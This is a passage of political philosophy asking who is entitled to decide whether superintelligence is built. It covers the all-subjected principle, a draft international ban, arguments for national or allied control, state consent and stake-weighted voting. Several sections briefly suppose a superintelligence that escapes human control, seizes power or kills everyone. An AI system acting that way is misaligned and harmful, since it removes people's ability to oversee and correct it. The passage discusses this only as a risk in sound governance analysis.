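The narrow reading has attractive results for some laws but not for others. Only women would have voted on Saudi Arabia's former ban on women driving. But only foreigners would have voted on the British rule that made foreign residents register with the police, and only polluters would vote on a law against polluting rivers, so the people who drink the water would have no say. A wide reading gives those people a vote, but only because they might become polluters one day, which is the wrong reason.

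Laws also last, so people who aren't subject to a law now may become subject to it later. An American of 17 doesn't yet have to register for military service, but he will within a year. If only current subjects count, it seems the country should vote again whenever someone turns 18. If future subjects count as well, an Australian who might move to Sweden has some claim to vote on a Swedish law that bans residents from running betting websites. Goodin and Arrhenius suggest a reason to refuse him, based on the law of nuisance. You can claim compensation for the fumes if someone builds a factory next to your house, but not if you build your house next to the factory, because you knew what you were moving to. The Australian would likewise be moving to a country that already had the law.

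Some laws, however, claim to apply everywhere. If Sweden forbade anyone in the world to run a betting website, everyone would be subject to Swedish law in that respect. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 forbids people of any nationality, anywhere, to give material support to terrorists, and states have long claimed the right to try pirates wherever they come from. In a 2016 article, Goodin concluded that the all-subjected principle also reaches far beyond existing electorates. Since "everyone everywhere in the world is strictly subject to those laws", as Beckman quotes him, a state that makes such laws has to give foreigners abroad a vote on them. This is less than the vote on virtually everything that Goodin had derived from affected interests, but no state comes close to granting it.

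Abizadeh tries to avoid this result by reading territorial conditions narrowly. He asks whom a state would have to reward if it rewarded people for obeying. It would be absurd to reward every person on earth for not committing murder in Sweden, so he argues that the Swedish law can't place a requirement on all of them. Beckman finds the test weak, since states hardly ever reward people for obeying. Inoue also rejects Abizadeh's solution, and proposes that being subject to a law under either a narrow reading or a suitably qualified wide one can be enough to give someone a vote.

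Beckman's own answer to Goodin is that a law has authority over a person only where legal institutions can settle that it applies, to the exclusion of rival laws. Otherwise everyone would live under every legal system in the world at once, each claiming final authority. His example is Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile. In 1998 a Spanish prosecutor charged him with crimes committed in Chile, and British police arrested him in London on a Spanish warrant. But British courts decided whether the warrant was valid, and the British government finally released him because of his health. Beckman concludes that Britain had authority over Pinochet, even though Spain claimed jurisdiction, and that no state can subject anyone outside its own territory to its authority. This keeps the electorate small, but it is strange to say that Spain did not subject Pinochet to its authority when he was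 in custody at its request.

Miller had suggested another limit, giving the vote only to people who are subject to a significant portion of a state's laws, which would exclude tourists. Goodin and Arrhenius object that the number of laws means little, because a parliament can put the same duties into one act or ten. A few laws with heavy penalties may also matter more to someone than all the rest. But to ask how much the laws matter to a person is to ask how they affect that person. Goodin and Arrhenius therefore suggest treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected principle, which has to supplement it anyway.

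### A permission, a ban and a ruler

Suppose the US Congress passes a law that lets licensed companies build superintelligence. On a narrow reading, only the companies are subject to the law, so only they should vote on the terms of their licences, as in the polluters' case. On a mixed reading, every resident of the United States should have a vote, including immigrants who cannot now vote for Congress. Foreigners get no vote on either reading, because the law requires nothing of them. If Congress passes no law and leaves the companies free to build, most Americans get no vote either.

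A worldwide ban would bind far more people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and think that superintelligence built with present methods could well cause human extinction. Their agreement would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The upper limit is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agreement would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the ban harder to verify, so it would bind university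 laboratories, start-ups and individual scientists as well as large companies.

The ban would take effect in stages. The United States and China, which have about a fifth of the world's people, would lead it and be the initial members of the Executive Council that governs it. Other states would join because of the two countries' influence, in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under economic sanctions. If a project anywhere still threatened to produce a superintelligence, the coalition would disrupt it. Scher and colleagues justify the small council by its members' power and the need to change the rules quickly.

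If coercion gives people a claim to a say, the other four-fifths have one too, because the threat of enforcement applies to anyone who might break the limits. On Beckman's account, however, the ban would bind Brazilians only through Brazilian law and courts, once Brazil had adopted it. The worldwide ban would then consist of many national decisions, each with its own voters, and would not require a world referendum.

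But this works badly in two cases. The coalition could change the limits after the agreement took effect, so Brazilians who had voted for one set of rules could end up under another chosen by Washington and Beijing. The people of a country that refused to join would be even worse off. The agreement would have no authority over them in Beckman's sense, so they would have no claim to a say in it, even while the coalition shut down their data centres by force.

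An AI system with lasting authority over everyone seems the easiest of the three cases. It would make rules for everyone and presumably enforce them, so everyone would be subject to it on both readings. A worldwide vote to install it would satisfy the principle only briefly, though, because the principle calls for a say in every law, and the system would go on making laws after the vote. People would have to keep the power to overrule it, and then its authority would not be lasting. (People born later would not even have had the first vote.)

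Even here the two readings can lead to different conclusions. Beckman thinks that a legal system has authority only if sufficiently many people recognize it. On his reading, people would therefore be entitled to a say in an AI system that most of them accepted, but not in one that ruled by force alone and that nobody accepted. The second system would still coerce them, which is a good reason not to rely on his reading alone.

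Neither reading covers the outcome that Scher and colleagues fear most. A superintelligence that escaped control might kill everyone without ever issuing an order or a threat, in which case its victims would not have been "subject" to it in either sense. The same problem arises outside AI. Governments start wars and leave treaties without making any new law for people to obey, yet we expect those decisions to be democratic too.

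### Why stopping may need more voters than starting

One country's permission may be enough for a company to build a superintelligence. That decision binds the company and, at most, the country's residents. An effective ban has to cover every country, so it binds everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. If the people a decision binds should make it, one country can allow superintelligence on its own, but banning it requires the whole world to agree.

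In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and there is "strong public buy-in". The all-subjected principle would require asking people before imposing such a ban, while the signatories want the public's agreement before lifting it.

Part of this asymmetry comes from comparing a national law with a worldwide one. A national ban binds the same residents as a national permission, and a worldwide treaty licensing superintelligence would bind as many people as a worldwide ban. The comparison is still realistic, because one country's permission may be enough to get a superintelligence built, and another country's ban can't prevent that.

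One might also say that the ban binds most people in name only, since a farmer in Peru will never own 17 H100s. *Who Should Decide?* rejects this kind of reasoning. Its author was subject to the British law against theft despite never being likely to steal anything in Britain. Goodin and Arrhenius are more open to the idea that subjection comes in degrees, and that people are less subject to a law the less able they are to break it. By that measure the ban falls mainly on chipmakers, AI companies and researchers, which reduces the asymmetry but also weakens the farmer's claim to a vote. The industry that the ban is meant to restrain would have the strongest claims, which is surely not what supporters of the principle want.

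A more promising reply is that the system one country allows could later rule or coerce people in all the others, who would have had no vote on whether to allow it. The all-subjected principle covers people who would be subject to a law if it passed, and the case of the 17-year-old shows that this can include people who come under it later. A Peruvian who came under the rule of a foreign superintelligence would be more like the 17-year-old than like the Australian, because she would have done nothing to bring it about. If the 17-year-old should have a vote on conscription, it is hard to see why the Peruvian shouldn't have one on allowing the system.

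The analogy is imperfect. The 17-year-old will turn 18 if he lives, but nobody knows whether a superintelligence will ever rule Peru. The Peruvian would also be subject to the system's rules, not to the law that let a company build it. A defender of the principle could argue that she should wait to vote until someone proposes giving the system power.

That is a fair answer if such a moment comes, but it fails if the system seizes power, or if its authority builds up through many small decisions, as Lazar and Pascal expect. The decision to grant permission may then be the last one that a vote could change. So the principle has to include people whom the system is likely enough to rule later, and somebody has to estimate that likelihood, as the all-affected principle also required. It would also be odd if the Peruvian got a vote because the system might govern her but not because it might kill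 her.

The asymmetry between the ban and the permission might also disappear if the permission is itself coercive. If protesters break into a data centre to stop a training run, the police remove them. Abizadeh would presumably say that the threat of removal, like the threat of force at a border, applies to everyone in the world. The permission would then need as wide an electorate as the ban. But the same argument would give the whole world a vote on every locked door, so it doesn't help us decide about data centres.

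That leaves the possibility that a ban doesn't need the agreement of everyone it binds. If building a superintelligence would put other people's lives at serious risk without their consent, then stopping the builder is like removing the intruder, who has no right to vote on whether he may come in. This seems right, and it fits Andrić's view that a majority can't make an unjust war acceptable. But it depends on the risk being serious, which some of the builders would dispute, and it justifies less than the draft agreement contains. A limit below the size of models that people already use, and some of the restrictions on research, would stop many projects that endanger nobody by themselves. Unlike the intruder, the people who would have to give up that work, or the benefits they expected from it, have a claim to a say in where the limits lie. Most of them live outside the two countries that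 would set those limits.

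## A nation, or an alliance of democracies, may decide

Both principles extend the vote on superintelligence far beyond any existing electorate. Some democratic theorists conclude that the principles start with the wrong question. These theorists first ask what a group of people needs to govern itself well, and they find those conditions mostly in states. If they are right, Americans could decide what American companies build, and outsiders could demand only that Americans consider their interests.

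### What a people needs in order to govern itself

Miller takes this approach in his paper in Bowman's collection, judging boundaries by two values, political equality and solidarity. Political equality requires that members have one vote each and, as far as possible, an equal chance to move decisions in the direction they favour. In a single vote, the majority usually gets its way and the minority gets nothing. But if the same people decide many matters together over the years, each can expect to be on the winning side more often than not. This is a reason to keep the membership stable rather than draw up a new electorate for every decision.

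This reasoning fails when one group wins every time. Its opponents can vote but never influence the outcome, and Miller would then consider redrawing the boundary. He borrows the philosopher Thomas Christiano's idea of a "common world", in which nearly all of each person's basic interests are tied to nearly everyone else's. Miller thinks existing states are the most likely places to find one, even though their borders are partly accidents of history.

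Solidarity matters to him for practical reasons. A democracy can't rely mainly on force, and people obey laws they voted against if they expect their opponents to do the same after losing. People who care about one another also look harder for decisions everyone can accept. Theorists disagree about where solidarity comes from. Some think any group can develop it by cooperating long enough, while others think the members must already share something, such as a culture. On the first view, a worldwide people could eventually form.

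Sarah Song, another political theorist, gives the state a larger role. Without a state, people disagree about what rights they have, and some ignore the rights of others. A state provides one public account of those rights, enforces it, and runs courts to settle disputes. It also gives representatives a definite group of people to answer to. If the electorate changed with each decision, politicians would hardly know whom they represented, and much of politics would become a fight over who gets to vote.

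A world state would have a fixed electorate, but Song rejects it too. She thinks it would be more open to corruption than an ordinary state, with worse consequences, and that each citizen would have very little say. The evidence on how a country's size affects democracy is mixed. Turnout is highest in very small countries such as Malta, yet one statistical comparison found that larger countries scored slightly better on a standard index of democracy. Song gives that result little weight because the index rates Switzerland as fully democratic from the 1840s, more than a century before Swiss women could vote in national elections.

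All of this concerns bodies that govern people on many matters for a long time. The case for a vote, whether national or worldwide, is weaker for a decision to build a superintelligence, because that decision could lead to an irreversible disaster. On Miller's account, people can accept defeat as equals because they will win other votes. If 52% of Americans approved of building a superintelligence and it then escaped human control, the other 48% would have no later votes to win.

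Solidarity among voters also does nothing to protect people outside the group. In Arrhenius's hypothetical referendum on nuclear tests, Americans may care a great deal about one another and still vote to let the fallout drift to Mexico.

Miller would consider merging two units if neither could make decisions without serious repercussions for the other, and he accepts that some kinds of decision belong at a higher level than the state. Decisions about superintelligence seem like strong candidates. But he thinks rules can be legitimate even if people have not voted on them. States can negotiate valuable international rules that nobody could put under direct democratic control. Because he also doubts that a democratized United Nations would decide well, his view points towards treaties.

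In *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*, Rodin (2025) follows the philosopher Bernard Williams in arguing that democratic legitimacy is an internal matter between a state and its own citizens. He argues that Abizadeh's unbounded demos would leave the question of legitimacy open forever. Rodin's view may explain why a government has the right to rule its citizens, but it is a different question what entitles Americans to conduct a training run that might kill a foreigner.

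### "No global demos, no global democracy"

Opponents of worldwide democracy often use this slogan, which comes from debates about the European Union. In *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, Laura Valentini holds that a political ideal is worth pursuing if it is desirable, if nobody has shown it to be out of reach, and if achieving it would not do too much harm. She finds four possible objections in the slogan and tests each against these conditions. Her reply doesn't depend on the all-affected principle, which she has since argued against using as a foundation for democracy.

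Valentini argues that some decisions concern everyone, whichever principle one prefers, so the slogan is false if it means that a worldwide electorate would have nothing to decide. Border controls and international property rules restrict people everywhere, while trade, finance and climate change affect important interests of nearly everyone. Decisions about superintelligence would be a clearer case than any of these.

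Valentini thinks humanity could not function as an electorate today, because people in different countries don't trust one another enough and don't all accept basic individual rights. She imagines a democratic world organization for the climate that votes to hold polluters responsible, which obliges the United States to take in millions of refugees from Bangladesh and the Maldives. She finds such a vote almost unthinkable, and expects that the United States would refuse to comply even if it passed.

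She rejects the stronger claim that humanity could never become an electorate. Large democracies already manage without much fellow feeling, and a jobless Spaniard may feel closer to a jobless American than to a rich Spanish banker. India and Canada show that very diverse federations can last. Voters in national democracies already find it hard to follow all the issues, as voters in a world democracy would, and parties follow much of the detail for them. In the European Parliament, members have long voted by party more than by nation.

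Valentini argues that a shared danger can unite people, just as a struggle against a despot can, so a world people could form without first suffering under a world despot. She cites Daniel Deudney's argument that communities able to do one another great violence have repeatedly accepted a common government for their own safety. AI might become a danger of this kind, although fear of a rival's AI can just as easily divide governments.

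The reply succeeds as a defence of a distant ideal. But Valentini herself warns that founding a global democracy before its preconditions exist could be dangerous. Her concession about the present is a good argument against setting up a world parliament soon, and it matters much more for AI than for trade, because companies may make the decisions about superintelligence long before those preconditions exist.

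The lack of a worldwide people explains why a worldwide vote might go badly, but it does not establish that one nation may decide for the world. It leaves open who, if anyone, has the right to impose a risk on people who were never asked.

### The case for letting democracies lead

Arguments for letting a nation or an alliance decide about AI usually rest on rivalry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that refusing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers". He also called it reckless to build too quickly. At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and of the societies that govern them.

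His company made the claim about authority more directly in May 2026. Anthropic argued that advanced AI will reflect the political system that produces it, and that responsibility for its rules should therefore rest with "democratically elected governments, not authoritarian regimes". Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, had already told a US Senate committee that decisions made now would determine whether people build these systems in democracies with the rule of law or in authoritarian states (Chhabra, 2025).

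Sam Altman also describes a race between democracies and authoritarian states, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*. He has suggested an international body to set norms, loosely modelled on the one that governs internet domain names. But he has told American lawmakers that the state should pay for safety testing without requiring its approval before models are released. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, and wanted the US government to lead a project that would stay far enough ahead to leave time for safety.

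The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a race for global dominance that the United States and its allies must win. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that President Trump had told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

These people disagree about how far governments should control the companies, but most of them argue that somebody will build very powerful AI soon, and that whoever does so first will shape the rules for everyone. They think elected governments are more likely to use that power decently because they have to answer to voters and courts, so it is better for democracies to build it first.

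The argument assumes that elected governments are in charge, which is only partly true so far. *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA* (Puel, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei has asked Congress to pass a law imposing the same kind of slowdown on all his competitors. Anthropic made this decision by itself, even though it wants elected governments to be responsible. Such a law would make Amodei's argument stronger, because American voters could at least punish the people who passed or weakened it.

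It also assumes that the rival will build if the democracies don't. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the short lead in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years, which is longer than any existing lead. He would pause at once, try very hard to reach an agreement with China, and resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, he would go as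 slowly as possible without losing.

Lifland and Amodei agree that it would be bad if China won the AI race. They disagree about what China would do if the United States stopped and offered a deal, and the United States would have to make the offer to find out.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, also questions how much a lead matters. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model doesn't obviously bring military domination, since factories, energy, engineers and allies matter too. Bauschard also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. That is a serious problem for the argument, because a superintelligence that nobody controls would not be accountable to voters, even if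 a democracy had built it.

Another argument is that elected governments will behave better, and on average they probably do, at least towards their own citizens. Yet even Amodei wants limits on them. In a January 2026 essay, reported by The Decoder, he wrote that democracies should use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". His list of dangerous tools includes AI-powered mass surveillance and propaganda tailored to one person over years. Elections don't rule these out, and they give a government little reason to avoid harming foreigners, who can't vote it out of office.

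The argument has drawn criticism in China. In September, Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted Amodei's hope that restrictions on China would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". A Chinese technology commentator, Xiang Ligang, called his rhetoric hostile and contradictory, since Amodei also says that slowing AI worldwide will require China's cooperation. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, which has never had to win a free national election, so its objection isn't evidence of what the Chinese people think. But Xiang is right about the tension, because it is hard to ask a government to slow down with you while you are trying to hold it back.

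If every step of the argument held, it would show that an American or allied superintelligence was better than a Chinese one. People elsewhere might well agree and hope that the Americans won, but they would still not have authorized the Americans to build a superintelligence.

### How many people these electorates include

The share of humanity in each group can be calculated from official population counts for 2024, when the world had about 8.2 billion people. The allied democracies in the table are the United States, the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and Norway. The figure for autocracies comes from the 2025 *Democracy Report* of V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that rates the political systems of nearly every country.

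| Group | People | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Voters in the 2024 US presidential election | 155 million | 1.9% |
| Residents of the United States | 340 million | 4% |
| Residents of the allied democracies | 1.1 billion | 14% |
| Residents of the United States and China | 1.75 billion | 21% |
| People living under autocracies | 5.8 billion | 72% |

The winner of the American election received about 77 million votes, from just under 1% of humanity. Adding India to the alliance would raise its share of humanity from 14% to 31%, but V-Dem classifies India as an electoral autocracy, a country whose elections aren't free and fair enough for it to count as a democracy. An alliance therefore faces the boundary problem at the level of countries, because whoever decides which ones count as democracies could double or halve the electorate.

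A decision can be legitimate even if only a small group makes it. Norwegians are a tiny part of humanity, but they are entitled to run their own schools. The size of the group matters here because a decision about transformative AI affects outsiders too.

The fact that 72% of people live under autocracies supports both sides. If each government cast a vote for its people, rulers who never won a fair election would vote on behalf of most of humanity, which is a good reason to distrust a worldwide assembly of governments. But an alliance of democracies would exclude the people who have the least say at home. A woman in Shanghai, for example, has no free vote on Chinese AI policy. Denying her a voice in an allied decision because she lives under a dictatorship would penalize her for a government she didn't choose.

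American voters have not consented to superintelligence either. No national electorate appears to have voted on whether anyone should build it. People have answered surveys about it, but their answers don't authorize anyone to build it. Puel's article describes the American elections of November 2026 as ones that Trump lost over AI. But people who vote for a member of Congress are also choosing on taxes, abortion and many other issues, and the winner can't tell which of these decided their votes.

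The closest thing to a direct vote came the same day, 3 November. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures in ten states to restrict the construction of data centers, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. Political Wire reported that voters sided against the data centers in nearly every one, and that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. According to the news site Capital B, opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

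These were real decisions by the people who would have lived next to the buildings, on a matter that local governments control. We can infer little from them about what the voters think of superintelligence, since someone who fears for her water supply may have no view on it. The decisions also could not settle the question of superintelligence, because a company that loses in one town can try the next, or another country. If enough places refused, construction would slow, and the voters would have affected AI policy for the whole world without anyone having asked them about it.

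### Governments that consent for their people

Perhaps no worldwide electorate is necessary, because governments can agree on behalf of their citizens. They do this when they sign treaties on trade or nuclear weapons, and Miller's defence of negotiated rules suggests that they could do it for AI. This method has the advantage that it already exists. It also accommodates people who want their own country to decide for them, since a treaty generally binds only the states that accept it.

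The value of such consent depends on the government that gives it. An elected government can claim some authorization from its people, though rarely on AI in particular. A dictator can commit his state under international law by signing a treaty, but his signature doesn't show that his subjects agreed. Consent given under pressure is weaker still. The draft ban by Scher and colleagues would use economic sanctions to bring some states in, and a government's decision to sign to escape sanctions is little evidence of what its people want.

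Consent by states, like the all-subjected principle, gives people a say over stopping the development of superintelligence but not over starting it. States accept duties by agreeing to treaties, but a company can start a dangerous training run without a treaty, because no general rule of international law forbids it. The people of Indonesia can consent, through their government, to limits on superintelligence, but nobody has to ask them before building it. For consent by states to achieve what its supporters want, building would have to be forbidden until other governments had agreed.

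In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, set up two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others discuss policy. Neither can forbid a training run. Creating a UN body with that power would also raise the problem of how to balance equality among states with equality among people, since one vote per state would give Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, as much say as India, with 1.45 billion.

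The UN is also slow. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, *The Science Diplomat* reported. Experts now have two years to write the rules, and the governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding. A lead of 6 to 12 months would be over long before such a process finished.

Talks between the United States and China are faster because they involve only the two leading powers. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary, without giving details, and that the Chinese account said AI should remain "always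 under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

So far the two governments have promised each other very little in writing. If they agreed to avoid dangerous training runs, they would reduce the risk to everyone else as well, and a Kenyan would have little reason to complain that nobody had asked her. She would have more reason to complain if they agreed to let both countries build superintelligence under rules convenient to themselves. Everyone outside the two countries would bear the risk of whatever the two governments decided was safe enough, and only Americans could vote against the people who signed the agreement.

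### Defending one's own people and endangering others

The argument from rivalry is strongest when it appeals to self-defence. A government may protect its people against an attack without the permission of the attacker or the rest of the world. Bauschard, who doubts most of Amodei's case, agrees that democracies should keep enough technological and military strength to deter aggression and defend themselves. Self-defence plainly includes building AI to protect power grids if a hostile state is about to use AI to break into them.

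But self-defence justifies harming bystanders much less easily than harming people who threaten you. Peru does not threaten the United States. If an American project might kill Peruvians, anyone defending it has to show that it leaves the Peruvians no worse off than they would otherwise be, or that the danger to them is small and unavoidable.

This depends heavily on the facts. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a Chinese superintelligence would bring a 10% chance of a worldwide catastrophe and an American one a 5% chance.

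- If China is certain to build unless the Americans get there first, and the Americans do stop it by getting there first, a Peruvian's risk falls from 10% to 5%.
- If both countries build, and the two dangers are independent of each other, the risk rises to 14.5%, because the chance of escaping both is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%.
- If China is certain to build otherwise, but an American lead may fail to stop it, the American project lowers the risk only if it stops the Chinese one more than about 47% of the time.
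- If there is an even chance that China would have held back, the Peruvian's risk without an American project is only 5%, and the American project can't reduce it at all.

The real probabilities are unknown, and a Peruvian may care about more than survival, such as which government ends up with the power. But the arithmetic shows why the dispute between Amodei and Lifland matters so much to bystanders. The American project protects them only if China would otherwise build transformative AI and the American lead prevents it. The American government and American companies currently judge for everyone whether those conditions hold, and they have the most to gain from concluding that they do.

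A nation's right to decide therefore varies with the decision. Americans may stop their own companies from building a dangerous machine without asking anyone abroad, because foreigners normally have no right to have one built for their benefit. Americans may also build defensive systems whose risks fall mostly on themselves. They have a much weaker claim to build a superintelligence that might escape control. They would have to justify it as necessary, and the facts might not support them. Necessity could hardly excuse choosing the system's values for foreigners or giving it lasting authority over them. An ally that had helped to win the race would have no more right to do these things, because neither country can give the other a right over third parties that it never had.

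Song's remedies for harm across borders would not add outsiders to the electorate. States can limit themselves by treaty. They can let foreign representatives speak in their legislatures, as Miller has proposed, or exchange a few seats that carry a vote on certain issues. They can also bring together randomly chosen citizens of the countries concerned to discuss a problem and recommend a solution. Congress could, for example, require a hearing for foreign representatives before it licensed a training run. Song admits that powerful states might treat these arrangements as token gestures. If Congress heard a Peruvian representative and then voted to go ahead, Peruvians would face the same danger as before.

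## Influence in proportion to what is at stake

If Congress let a Peruvian representative speak but not vote, she would have some influence over an American training run, though less than a senator. Influence comes in degrees, and so do the effects of a decision. Building a superintelligence might cure one person's cancer, make another person rich and slightly change a third person's job. The principles discussed so far mainly determine who should have a say at all, and leave open whether these three people should have an equal say.

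In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argue that power over any decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it. Someone with no stake gets no power, so the principle determines who belongs to the demos as well as how to divide power within it. In effect, it extends the all-affected principle by specifying how much say each affected person should have.

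### Weighting votes by stakes

A person's stake is how much better or worse off she would be under one option than under the other. Suppose the options are to build a system now or to wait, and let I(build) and I(wait) stand for how well each option serves her interests. Then

stake = |I(build) − I(wait)|.

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so a person who would gain 5 from building has the same stake as one who would lose 5. Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure interests by how well a person's life goes, not by how much money she has. Feeling strongly about a decision does not by itself give anyone a stake in it.

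They regard equal votes as the right rule when stakes are roughly equal, which they think is true of citizens in a general election. If only one person has a stake, as with her own beliefs or where she lives, she should have all the power. They see individual rights as an application of the same principle rather than an outside limit on democracy.

Under weighted majority rule, each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake, and the option with more weight behind it wins. If everyone votes for the option that is better for her, the winner is also the option that better serves everyone's interests in total. This is because votes for building are weighted by what those voters would gain and votes against it by what those voters would lose, so building wins only if the total gains are larger than the total losses.

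Even if officials knew everyone's stake in a decision, they would still need a vote to choose the better option. They would know how much the decision matters to each person but not which option she prefers, which people reveal by voting.

Stakes have to be calculated separately for each pair of options, because someone may care a great deal whether a company builds now or waits but hardly at all whether it waits or stops for good. Weighting votes by these stakes also prevents the cycles that can occur under majority voting. Suppose a third of voters rank the options build, wait, ban. Another third rank them wait, ban, build. The rest think a delay would only help a rival, and rank them ban, build, wait. With equal votes, building beats waiting, waiting beats a ban, and a ban beats building, each by two to one. Whoever sets the order of the votes can then determine the result. Weighted votes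 can't produce a cycle, because each option has a single total and the option with the higher total always wins.

### A hundred people and one project

Suppose a company plans to build a powerful AI system now instead of waiting, and this would affect 100 people. Its 4 owners would gain 20 each, and 16 suppliers would gain 1 each. The other 80 would lose 1 each, perhaps because their work would pay less.

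A risk of catastrophe that everyone shares would make building worse by 1 for each of the 100. The owners would then gain 19 each, the suppliers would neither gain nor lose, and the others would lose 2 each.

| Who decides | Without the shared risk | With the shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| The 4 owners alone | Build | Build |
| All 100, with one vote each | Wait, 80 to 20 | Wait, 80 to 4 |
| All 100, weighted by stake | Build, 96 to 80 | Wait, 160 to 76 |

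Without the shared risk, a head count doesn't reflect how much the owners gain. The owners gain 80 and the suppliers 16, which together is more than the 80 that everyone else loses. Once the shared risk is included, a vote among the owners alone leaves out how much everyone else loses. Each person loses only 1 from the risk, which is small compared with an owner's gain, but the group loses 100, far more than the 16 by which gains exceeded losses before.

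If the risk imposes an expected loss of r on each person, the gains from building exceed the losses by 16 − 100r. Building stops being worthwhile for the group as a whole once r reaches 0.16, but for an owner only once r reaches 20. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for each person, these thresholds correspond to a 0.16% and a 20% chance of catastrophe. Owners who are neither reckless nor indifferent to their own survival would still accept a risk 125 times as high as the group should, even though a catastrophe would hurt them as badly as anyone else.

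The difference grows with the number of people exposed. If a million more people shared the risk and gained nothing, the owners' calculation would stay the same, but the total loss would be far larger. Shared benefits work the same way. If building made everyone better off by 1 instead of worse off, say by leading to a new medicine, it would win by 116 to 0. So the example shows that people with large private gains give too little weight to effects everyone shares, good or bad, but it doesn't show that waiting is right.

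In the version with the shared risk, equal and weighted votes also lead to the same decision. If the main danger of superintelligence threatens everyone, giving a vote to the people who now lack one may matter more than getting the weights exactly right.

The 80 might still ask why they should accept a rule under which they can lose to 20 people. Katharina Berndt Rasmussen gives a reason in Bowman's collection. The political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor had shown that a person who doesn't know what she will have to vote on, and wants to get her way as often as possible, should choose simple majority rule. But she probably cares more about getting her way when a lot is at stake for her, in which case she should choose weighted votes. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 100 would expect to gain 0.16 from building without the shared risk, and to lose 0.84 with it. Weighted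 voting leads to the better choice for her in both cases. But the 80 already know who they are, so this argument might not persuade them.

### What counts as a greater total

The theorem allows the same gain to count for more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Brighouse and Fleurbaey transform each person's level of well-being with a function that rises more slowly at higher levels, and then take the differences. Adding up the unweighted gains is a special case.

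This choice can reverse the result. Suppose that, in the version without the shared risk, the owners start at 100 and everyone else at 9, and that the function is the square root. An owner who goes from 100 to 120 now has a stake of about 0.95, since √100 is 10 and √120 is about 10.95. The combined stake in favour of building, including the suppliers, is about 6.4. The 80 people who fall from 9 to 8 have a combined stake of about 13.7, so waiting wins even when there is no risk of catastrophe.

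In their 2020 article on weighting votes, Angell and Huseby object to building a theory of justice into the weights, because people disagree about what justice requires and should settle that disagreement democratically. If an expert chooses the square root before the vote, he or she has already decided much of what the voters were supposed to decide. Angell and Huseby would weight votes only by how much each decision affects each person. They also claim that on Brighouse and Fleurbaey's view, two people who are equally well off have equal stakes even if a decision affects one of them far more. The formula in the theorem doesn't have this result, because it depends on how much each person's position would change. The objection about disagreement still holds, but it also applies to some extent to Angell and Huseby's own proposal, since voters disagree about which effects on a life matter most.

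Both pairs of theorists address the worry that the rich would get more votes because they have more money to lose. They reply that a billion dollars may make little difference to the life of someone who already has several billion. Angell and Huseby add that poor people may have stronger interests than a billionaire in the same decision, for example if it threatens a place on which their way of life depends. So the owners' 20 has to represent an improvement in their lives, not the value of their shares. Shareholder meetings, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention as an existing use of weighted votes, count only shares, so a person whom the company's product might kill has no votes unless she owns stock.

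### When nobody knows the odds

The example assumed that everyone's gains and losses were known, but with superintelligence even the size of the risk is in dispute. Two forecasters might agree on everything in the example except the chance of a catastrophe, in which each person would again lose 100. If one puts the chance at 0.1%, building wins by 94 to 88. If the other puts it at 10%, waiting wins by 1,024 to 40. Whoever chooses the forecast therefore chooses the weights, and may in effect choose the result. A company that estimated the stakes in its own project would have an obvious reason to prefer the lower estimate.

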